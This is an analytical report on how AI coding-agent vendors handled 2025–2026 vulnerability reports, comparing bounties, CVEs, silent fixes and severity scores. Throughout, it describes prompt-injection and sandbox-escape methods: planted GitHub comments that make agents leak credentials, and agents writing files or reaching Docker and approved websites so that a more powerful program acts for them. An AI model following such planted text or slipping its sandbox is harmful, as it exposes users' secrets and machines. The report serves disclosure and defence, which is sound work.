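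Anthropic says it added a security warning on February 5 as "proactive security hardening", and it seems to have issued no release note, advisory or CVE for the change. The record doesn't show that Anthropic rejected Wiz's report and then quietly fixed the flaw. But the change was a silent fix whichever company is right about the dates, unless one accepts that a prompt naming the wrong file was never a flaw. Anthropic does sometimes announce such changes. Its *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) presents a new prompt before Claude Code writes files that can run code as one of the week's main features.

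A user who had pinned Claude Code to a version before the warning would have had no reason to upgrade over this flaw until Wiz published in July. A warning about links also doesn't cover every way of switching files. In *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, Jha describes a Claude Code flaw on macOS and scores it at 7.7. A hostile project could replace the approved file with another between the permission check and the write.

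## Agents on GitHub, 2025–2026: bounties paid without a CVE or an advisory

Many coding agents on GitHub run with nobody present to read an approval prompt, so a better prompt would not help there. When someone proposes a change to a project (a pull request) or reports a bug (an issue), GitHub's automation service can start a job (a workflow) in which an agent reviews the change or sorts the report. The project's owner decides beforehand what the agent may do. The agent has an access key for its AI model, and often one for the project too, while it reads text that a stranger may have written.

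Security engineer Aonan Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to show that planted text could make three coding agents on GitHub reveal their keys. Guan published the attack, which he calls Comment and Control, on April 15, 2026, in a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026). All three vendors had paid for the reports, but none had issued a CVE or an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

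### Three reports and three payments

The sums below come from Guan. The dates for Anthropic and for GitHub's payment come from The Next Web, and the month of the GitHub report comes from *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* on VibecodedThis, a small news site.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot coding agent |
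| Reported | October 2025 | No date from Guan | February 2026 |
| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
| Vendor's response | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added warnings to the model's instructions | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| CVE or advisory | None | None | None |

GitHub first closed the report as Informative. It called the problem a known issue with no significant security risk, and also said it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code showing that GitHub had built a filter to keep these keys away from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report, but in its final answer it still called the leak a "previously identified architectural limitation" and presented the $500 as thanks for a thoughtful submission.

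The filter is good evidence that GitHub didn't regard the leak as acceptable. Under its current Copilot rules, a report is eligible if the agent reached a secret outside its assignment, and Guan had extracted four credentials. But bounty programmes often pay nothing for a flaw the vendor already knows about, so $500 may have been generous if GitHub did know about this one. The Copilot attack also needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, although that person couldn't see the planted text on the page.

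In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said Google's fix left the agent's tools unchanged. He said Anthropic had blocked only one command and its agent still had more tools than a reviewer needs, so the attack would still work in principle with different planted text. He hadn't tried to get fully past Anthropic's fix.

### How a 9.4 earned $100

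Guan says Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, which is Critical, so a dispute over severity can't be why it paid so little.

Anthropic may have considered how many projects were exposed when it set the bounty. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by a change that an outsider proposes from their own copy of the project. An outsider could attack Anthropic's reviewer only where the project's owner had set up the workflow differently. The rarity of that setup doesn't lower a CVSS score, but staff can consider it when they set a bounty.

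Anthropic's stated reason, which it gave to Guan, was that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the tool's public description, Anthropic now says to use it only "to review trusted PRs" (pull requests) and recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contributor's workflow before it runs. The advice is sensible, but it makes the security reviewer unsuitable for unapproved changes from strangers, which most need review. Anthropic also updated the documentation after Guan's report, and if the warning was new, it was a poor reason to pay less for the report that had prompted it.

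The rule behind the reward is harder to identify. In April 2026, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* attributed the small sum to Anthropic's HackerOne programme, which treats agent tools separately from other findings. That explains the category but not the amount. A likelier explanation is the discretionary $100 award in Anthropic's May 2026 policy for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation, as Guan's report did. However, the policy came about six months after the payment, so Anthropic would have had to be following the practice already. Anthropic had also changed the tool's code, which goes beyond what the award describes.

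Anthropic paid far more for a flaw with a lower score in another of its GitHub products. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could bypass the check meant to limit Claude Code GitHub Actions to people with write access. RyotaK reported this on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic rated his findings 7.8 under CVSS 4.0 and paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for bypasses he reported later, for a total of $4,800, or 48 times what Guan's team received.

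Anthropic had promised in its documentation that only users with write access could trigger the tool, and RyotaK defeated that control, whereas Anthropic had made no promise that the security reviewer would resist planted text. The damage from RyotaK's attack could also have spread further, because an attacker could have altered the source code of Claude Code GitHub Actions and reached every project that used it.

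But a missing promise can't be the whole explanation. RyotaK had also reported an unsafe option in Anthropic's example workflow, and the documentation already marked that option as risky. He describes the rating and payment as covering "these vulnerabilities" together, so Anthropic evidently took that report seriously despite the warning.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Two more reports about Claude Code in GitHub workflows arrived in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's threat researchers sent one on April 29. Anthropic had isolated the agent's commands from the workflow's secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that isolation. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128 on May 5. Microsoft (2026), published on June 5, mentions no CVE or payment.

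The other came from Elad Meged of Novee Security, who also found the folder-trust flaw in Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged first disclosed his findings in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. He had stolen secrets from the vendors' own projects, using their default settings.

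Meged's Claude Code flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code had approved in advance an entire public website where anyone can publish, so planted text could make the agent pass secrets to an attacker without a permission prompt. According to the CVE Program's record, GitHub reserved the number on June 12 and published it on June 23, over a month before Meged went public. The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163.

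| Reporter | Anthropic's fix | Severity | Payment | CVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guan and colleagues | November 2025, according to the payment date | 9.4 | $100 | None |
| RyotaK | January 16, 2026, for the main flaw | 7.8 | $4,800 | None mentioned |
| Microsoft | May 5, 2026 | None published by Microsoft | None mentioned | None named |
| Meged | Version 2.1.163 | 6.0 | None in the CVE record | CVE-2026-54316 |

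Only the flaw with the lowest score got a CVE. This is consistent with Anthropic's other CVEs for skipped prompts, because according to its record, the program approved addresses "without a permission prompt" and ignored the user's limits on tools. The product also matters, since Guan's and RyotaK's findings concerned separate GitHub tools and Anthropic's CVEs are mostly for Claude Code itself. Microsoft's case doesn't fit the product explanation, because Anthropic fixed that flaw in Claude Code.

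Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic issued several patches before assigning the CVE. In his talk, Meged described three rounds of fixes over about three months. Anthropic had at first said that one of his findings, a way to read files outside the project, was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in data theft. Meged then found a way to get the data out.

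Outside scores for this flaw vary widely:

| Source | CVSS version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE record | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) (draft) | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) | 3.1 | 9.1 |

Red Hat, a US software company, judged that the attack was difficult, needed a user to take part and harmed only confidentiality:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.620

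The sum is 5.215, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3. No user takes part in an unattended workflow, and changing only the rating for user interaction raises the score to 5.9. If the attack also counts as easy, the score is 7.5. Wiz's score of 9.1 is too high on any of these readings. Under version 3.1, a flaw that only leaks data can't score above 8.6, so a score of 9.1 requires that the attacker could also change data or disrupt a service, and the CVE record rules out both.

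Meged's OpenAI finding concerned a workflow that ran Codex twice. A stranger's text could make the first run leave instructions in the shared folder, and the second run, which had more access, would then follow them. Meged said OpenAI separated the two runs, made the sandbox read-only and added the instruction file to the files it protects. OpenAI doesn't appear to have assigned a CVE.

The best argument for that decision is that Codex behaved as designed. It is meant to load instructions from the project folder, and the mistake was in how OpenAI set up its own workflow, which only OpenAI could fix. This argument is fairly strong for the workflow but weaker for the instruction file. If OpenAI extended the protection in Codex itself, people using older versions don't have it, and their own workflows may share a folder in the same way.

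OpenAI does issue CVEs for Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious folder run code on the machine of a user who opened it. OpenAI received the researchers' report on June 2, and the advisory, with CVE-2026-19591, came out 100 days later, on September 10. The flaw was an ordinary failure to check input, which is easier to separate from the product's design than an agent following instructions in a file it reads.

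### Do users of a self-updating tool need an advisory?

In the replies that Guan quotes, the vendors don't explain why they issued no CVEs for Comment and Control. The case for not issuing one is strongest for Copilot's coding agent. GitHub runs it as a service, so any change reaches every customer at once and there is no old version for a scanner to find. Anthropic could make a similar argument about its security reviewer. Its sample workflow fetches the latest code from the tool's main branch each time it runs, so a project that copied the sample would have received the fix automatically, and its owner would not have needed an advisory telling her to upgrade.

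Many teams pin a workflow to a fixed version of a tool so that an attacker who takes over the tool's source code can't change what the workflow runs. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code GitHub Actions shows why they do this. But a pinned workflow also keeps the old flaw until somebody changes the version number, so when a vendor fixes a flaw without announcing it, the projects that took this precaution stay exposed longest.

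Automatic updates also don't protect keys that an attacker has already taken. Guan points out that the stolen keys could appear in a workflow's log, which few people check, and leave no trace in the discussion of the change. Even a project that got Anthropic's fix on the first day would have needed to check its old logs and replace its keys, but its owner had no reason to do so until Guan published.

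An update may also not fix unsafe settings. RyotaK found that many projects had inherited the unsafe option in Anthropic's example workflow. He reported it on January 17, 2026, and on February 17 attackers exploited a similar mistake in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. It isn't clear that an advisory would have prevented this, since Anthropic's documentation already contained a warning. But a dated notice would at least have reached people who had copied the example months earlier and had no reason to reread the documentation.

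Such a notice need not say much, and Anthropic evidently considers a CVE worthwhile even when software updates automatically. In February 2026, the company published an advisory for CVE-2026-24053, a flaw that let Claude Code write files outside the project without asking. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), says that users on automatic updates already have the fix and adds, "Users performing manual updates are advised to update to the latest version."

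The following month, Anthropic handled a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox differently. The sandbox limits the addresses an agent's commands can reach, and the flaw let traffic out to addresses the user hadn't approved. The dates below come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

| Date | Event | According to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 20, 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available with the flaw | Guan |
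| March 27, 2026 | Anthropic adds the fix to the sandbox's public source code | Anthropic |
| March 31, 2026 | Anthropic ships the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 | Anthropic |
| April 3, 2026 | Guan reports the flaw; Anthropic later closes the report as a duplicate | Anthropic for the date, Guan for the closure |

Guan dates the fix slightly later, to version 2.1.90. He complains that Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own team had found and fixed the problem before his report. If Anthropic's dates are right, the duplicate label is justified, but whether users should be told about the flaw doesn't depend on who found it. The flaw had been in the product for 162 days by March 31, and anyone who read the public source code could have learned of it four days before Claude Code users received the fix.

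An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE, CVE-2025-66479. A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it until Anthropic released a fix on November 26, 2025, 37 days after the sandbox's release. The CVE names the sandbox library, not Claude Code. The error was in the library, but Guan argues that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists, so a team that had relied on the setting during those 37 days got no warning that it hadn't worked.

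When a fix is partial, an advisory that names a "fixed version" could give users false confidence. Anthropic blocked one command in its security reviewer, but Guan says other commands would work equally well for an attacker. An advisory can instead say that the risk remains and tell users which setting reduces it. For the security reviewer, that setting requires a maintainer's approval before the workflow runs on an outsider's change. Anthropic already recommends it in the tool's description.

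## Two large batches of reports: how many led to a CVE or a payment

Most of these cases are public because a researcher chose to write about them, and a refusal or an odd rating makes a better story than a routine fix. Two teams have published results for whole batches of reports, which give a fairer picture. Nil Ashkenazi and Philip Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, presented 81 reports at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. Pillar Security followed on July 20, 2026, with seven findings and the vendors' responses.

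### The Black Hat reports

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's *Bad Vibes* sorts its reports into three groups: commands that ran without approval, access to files that should have been off limits, and sandbox escapes. Adding up its three tables by product gives these totals. A reserved CVE is a number that a CNA has set aside but not yet published.

| Product | Reports | CVEs | Of these, reserved only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
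| Claude Code | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four Microsoft and GitHub products | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Twelve products from smaller or other companies | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 81 | 17 | 10 |

The figures are approximate. One of the three tables gives a total of 43 reports, but its rows add up to 42. The speakers say there were 18 CVEs, but their tables list 17. They stopped counting after 81 reports. Their abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *Bad Vibes* (2026), names Amazon Q among the affected products, but none of the tables includes it.

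On these numbers, 21% of the reports led to a CVE, or 22% using the speakers' own total of 18. The share was lower at the large vendors. Microsoft (with GitHub), Google, AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor had 9 CVEs for 63 reports (14%), while the other companies had 8 for 18 (44%). Small companies are probably less likely to be CNAs, so a researcher can ask someone else for a CVE number without waiting for the company to refuse. Among the large vendors, GitHub has assigned the numbers for several Claude Code and Cursor flaws, while Google and AWS assign their own and had no CVEs for 20 reports. This difference may be a coincidence, since a vendor still has to ask GitHub for a number.

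Anthropic and Cursor issued CVEs for different kinds of flaw. Two of the four Claude Code reports about commands led to a CVE, and none of the six about files did. For Cursor, three of the eight reports about files led to a CVE, and none of the three about commands did. This fits Cursor's description of its command allowlist as "best-effort" and Anthropic's long list of CVEs for misread commands, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

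The speakers say that most of the large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. They mention "many more fixes and acknowledgements" but don't give a number. That number would be the most useful one for customers, because it would help show how many of the fixes were silent.

### What the vendors paid

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received around $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor. Those four companies received 48 of the reports, an average of about $1,040 per report. If only half of those reports earned anything, the average payment was about $2,080. Individual payments may have varied widely, as Anthropic's did for reports about its GitHub tools. The speakers don't name Microsoft or GitHub among the companies that paid, although both run bounty programmes.

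Contest prizes are far higher. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, runs the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Its *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) lists a $20,000 prize for a Claude Code flaw that Anthropic already knew about, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a $40,000 award for a Codex flaw. These prizes also pay for a live demonstration, so they are a poor guide to what a flaw is worth to its vendor. A bounty programme would probably have closed the Claude Code report as a duplicate and paid nothing.

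The 21% and the $1,040 are both imperfect measures of how often reports succeed. The reports differ in severity, and any minor ones about Kiro may have fallen below AWS's minimum score for a CVE. Some reports were probably duplicates, and vendors probably refused others. The speakers note that not every vendor considered running an attacker's program through prompt injection a severe problem, but they don't say how many reports this affected. One CVE can also cover several flaws, as RyotaK's did.

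CVEs also arrive late. Ten of the 17 were still unpublished at the time of the talk, and vendors may have assigned more since. The results for Pillar's batch changed considerably within a few weeks.

### Pillar's seven findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in nearly all seven, the agent stays inside its sandbox but writes a file, or contacts a service, that a more powerful program on the same machine then acts on. Pillar sells a product that watches for this, so it has an interest in showing that sandboxes fail, but later CVE records confirm several of the flaws.

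One finding affected three products, so there were nine vendor decisions:

| Finding | Product | Vendor's decision | CVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent could start a program outside the macOS sandbox | Antigravity | Valid, but downgraded | None named |
| Agent could plant a task that ran when the user reopened the project | Antigravity | Valid, but downgraded | None named |
| Agent could reach the user's files through Docker | Cursor | Fixed; rated High | CVE-2026-73218 |
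| Same | Codex | Paid, but marked informational | Declined |
| Same | Gemini CLI | Not a bug; already documented | None named |
| A command trusted by name could change files | Codex | Fixed; high-severity bounty | Pending in July |
| Project hooks ran without their own approval | Cursor | Fixed | CVE-2026-48124 |
| Editor ran a Python program the agent had replaced | Cursor | Fixed | CVE-2026-73217 |
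| Disguised version-control folder got past the sandbox's rules | Cursor | Fixed | Pending in July |

Cursor fixed all four flaws reported to it, though the posts mention no payment. The hook flaw was the first to get a CVE. Cohen (2026) explains in *The hook was already in the workspace* that Cursor accepted hooks written for Claude Code and ran them outside the approval process that covers the agent's own commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 and a publication date of June 15. Cursor had released the fix in version 3.0 on April 2, so customers waited 74 days for the CVE. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the CVE number on May 20, 48 days into that wait.

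For the Docker flaw, also fixed in 3.0, the wait was 131 days. Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved and published CVE-2026-73218 on the same day, August 11, three weeks after Pillar's post. The publicity from Pillar may have sped this up. The flaw with the replaced Python program is CVE-2026-73217, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* gives the fixed version as 3.1.2. Lisichkin's *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026) lists that CVE as still pending.

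On July 20, one of Pillar's nine cases (11%) had a CVE. A few weeks later, three did (33%), though no vendor had changed its decision. The Black Hat figure of 21% could easily have changed by as much.

### OpenAI's high-severity bounty

Codex had a built-in list of commands that it treated as harmless, but one of them could write to files. The flaw went through a mostly ordinary process, and *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) gives the dates.

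| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 7 | Fogel reports the flaw through Bugcrowd |
| January 8 | Bugcrowd asks for help reproducing it; Pillar sends a video |
| January 15 | Bugcrowd passes the report to OpenAI |
| January 22 | OpenAI rates it P2 and says a fix is under way |
| January 29 | OpenAI confirms a CVSS score of 8.6 |
| February 4 | OpenAI ships the fix in version 0.95.0 |
| February 17 | OpenAI pays a bounty |
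| July 20 | Pillar publishes; the CVE is still pending |

OpenAI took 28 days to fix the flaw, the same time Google took to fix one in Gemini CLI the summer before. The flaw still had no CVE 166 days after OpenAI's fix.

Bugcrowd's staff couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the planted text. Fogel had to persuade them that the attack could still work, since a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth. A less persistent researcher might have lost a high-severity report at this stage. Staff who test only whether the model follows the planted text can miss a faulty check that fails to stop the attack whenever the model complies.

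### One finding, three answers

Accounts differ on whether the flaw involving Docker Desktop, a common developer tool whose background service has broad access to the machine, has been fixed. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the problem "has also since been resolved" for all three products. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors have patched, which seems inconsistent with its own report that Google left two flaws unpatched. The confusion probably comes from Pillar's summary table, which marks the shared finding as fixed but links only to Cursor's advisory.

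*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a different response from each vendor. Cursor fixed the flaw and rated it High. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't meant to behave this way, but said the attack depended on the user's settings and machine. It paid for the report, marked it as informational and declined to assign a CVE. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already covered the risk, so it didn't consider this a bug.

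OpenAI's reason was that its current permissions block access to services like Docker's unless the user allows it. That is fair if it was true of the version Lisichkin tested, but his account suggests that turning on network access was enough. Cursor's version of the flaw similarly required the user to turn on network access and have Docker installed. NVD's later *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) reflects this in its score of 7.7, with the field for special conditions marked "present". Accounting for an unusual setup in the score is better than denying a CVE, because customers with that setup still get a warning.

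OpenAI had used a similar argument in the spring. The Zero Day Initiative reported another Codex flaw on February 24, and OpenAI reproduced it but rejected the report on April 13 as outside its bounty programme, according to Zero Day Initiative (2026). The Zero Day Initiative replied that it doesn't accept bounties and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI then said the flaw was not in the default Codex product, and the Zero Day Initiative decided to publish the flaw without a fix.

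The CVE Program's exclusion for well-documented changes to default settings gives Google's answer some support. But people turn on a sandbox so that they don't have to think through every route out of it. A warning in the documentation helps only those who read it and realise it applies to a tool they are already running.

### Does planted text make an attack difficult?

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities and praised the quality of the research, but then downgraded them as "difficult to exploit". It said the first attack needed "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection", meaning that an attacker has to trick the user, or the user has to trust a project that contains planted text. Pillar doesn't say whether Google paid anything. The Next Web, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

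In such an attack, a developer opens a project containing planted text, the model follows the text, and the product's safeguards fail to stop the resulting actions.

Developers often open strangers' projects, and the organisers of Pwn2Own evidently regard this as normal use. The rules in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 New Targets and Categories* allow a contestant to start from a hostile project, as long as the attack uses "a common coding agent use case".

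The model's cooperation is less certain, and here Google has a point. But an attacker can plant the text once and wait for many developers. If the model follows it with probability p, and each developer's session is independent, the chance that at least one of n developers is caught is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With Fogel's example of one success in ten and only 20 developers, that is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

So the attack can be unlikely to work on any particular developer and still be likely to work on someone.

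Once the model complies, the safeguard is usually certain to fail. At the Berlin contest, five teams attacked Codex, and only one attempt failed, according to Trend Micro, which runs the Zero Day Initiative. This suggests that a skilled attacker can get past the model and the safeguards often enough to do it in front of an audience. The contest doesn't show how many developers would open a hostile project, because opening it is part of the test.

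Even if the attack really is difficult, that shouldn't lower the rating by much. Google didn't publish a CVSS score for either flaw, but the 7.8 that Microsoft gave Copilot is a reasonable comparison. Microsoft had already counted the developer's part under user interaction. Changing the attack complexity from low to high as well gives:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.048

Sum with impact = 1.048 + 5.873 = 6.921, which CVSS rounds up to 7.0

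That is still High.

Google had better arguments available for the first flaw. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, says the attack required the user to turn off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and to let the agent run every command without asking. Both requirements limit how many people the flaw could affect. Lisichkin replies that people let the agent run commands without asking when they tire of approving them, and that those who also turn on the sandbox do so because they expect protection. He is probably right about both, but a flaw that requires the user to loosen two settings is still less urgent than one that works by default.

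*A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the second flaw worked even in Secure Mode. The user had to restart Antigravity and reopen the project, but most developers eventually do that anyway, and the planted text could make the agent suggest it.

Other vendors have assigned CVEs to flaws with the same precondition. Cursor's hook flaw closely resembles the second Antigravity flaw, because in both the agent writes a settings file that the editor later acts on. GitHub assigned the Cursor flaw a CVE and rated the attack's complexity as low. Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-55607 to an escape from Claude Code's macOS sandbox that, according to GitLab, required the user to download a malicious project and run Claude Code on it. Exploiting OpenAI's two Codex CVEs from the contest also required the target to open a malicious folder. One of them, CVE-2026-19593, involved settings that Codex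 failed to check, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). Google itself had fixed the Antigravity flaw in Pillar's January report and paid for the report, although that attack also worked through text planted in a public project, as SecurityWeek noted.

Difficulty is therefore a defensible reason for Google to pay less, particularly for the first flaw, but a weak reason to leave either unrepaired.

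### What vendors' policies would lead a researcher to expect

Google's objection is not among the most common ones. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel at all. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. When vendors explained why they excluded certain AI flaws, they gave these reasons:

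| Reason for exclusion | Vendors |
| --- | --- |
| No demonstrated impact | 8 |
| The model behaved as expected | 7 |
| The result can't be reproduced reliably | 5 |
| The risk is low | 4 |
| The flaw can't be patched | 2 |

Fogel's Codex report ran into the reproducibility objection before OpenAI accepted it. Google's "difficult to exploit" is closest to low risk.

How a researcher describes a flaw seems to matter a good deal. The policies put authorisation flaws in scope in all eight mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. An approval bypass can usually be described as either an authorisation flaw or prompt injection. These counts suggest that a researcher should describe the permission the agent ignored before the planted text.

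Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues studied vendors' written policies rather than how they handled reports, and their data ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI launched their newest programmes. Their categories are a poor guide to how often the Black Hat reports led to CVEs. They class Google and Anthropic as active supporters of AI reports, and Cursor as silent because its policy didn't mention AI flaws. But 23% of the Black Hat reports to Cursor led to CVEs, compared with 21% for Anthropic and none for Google.
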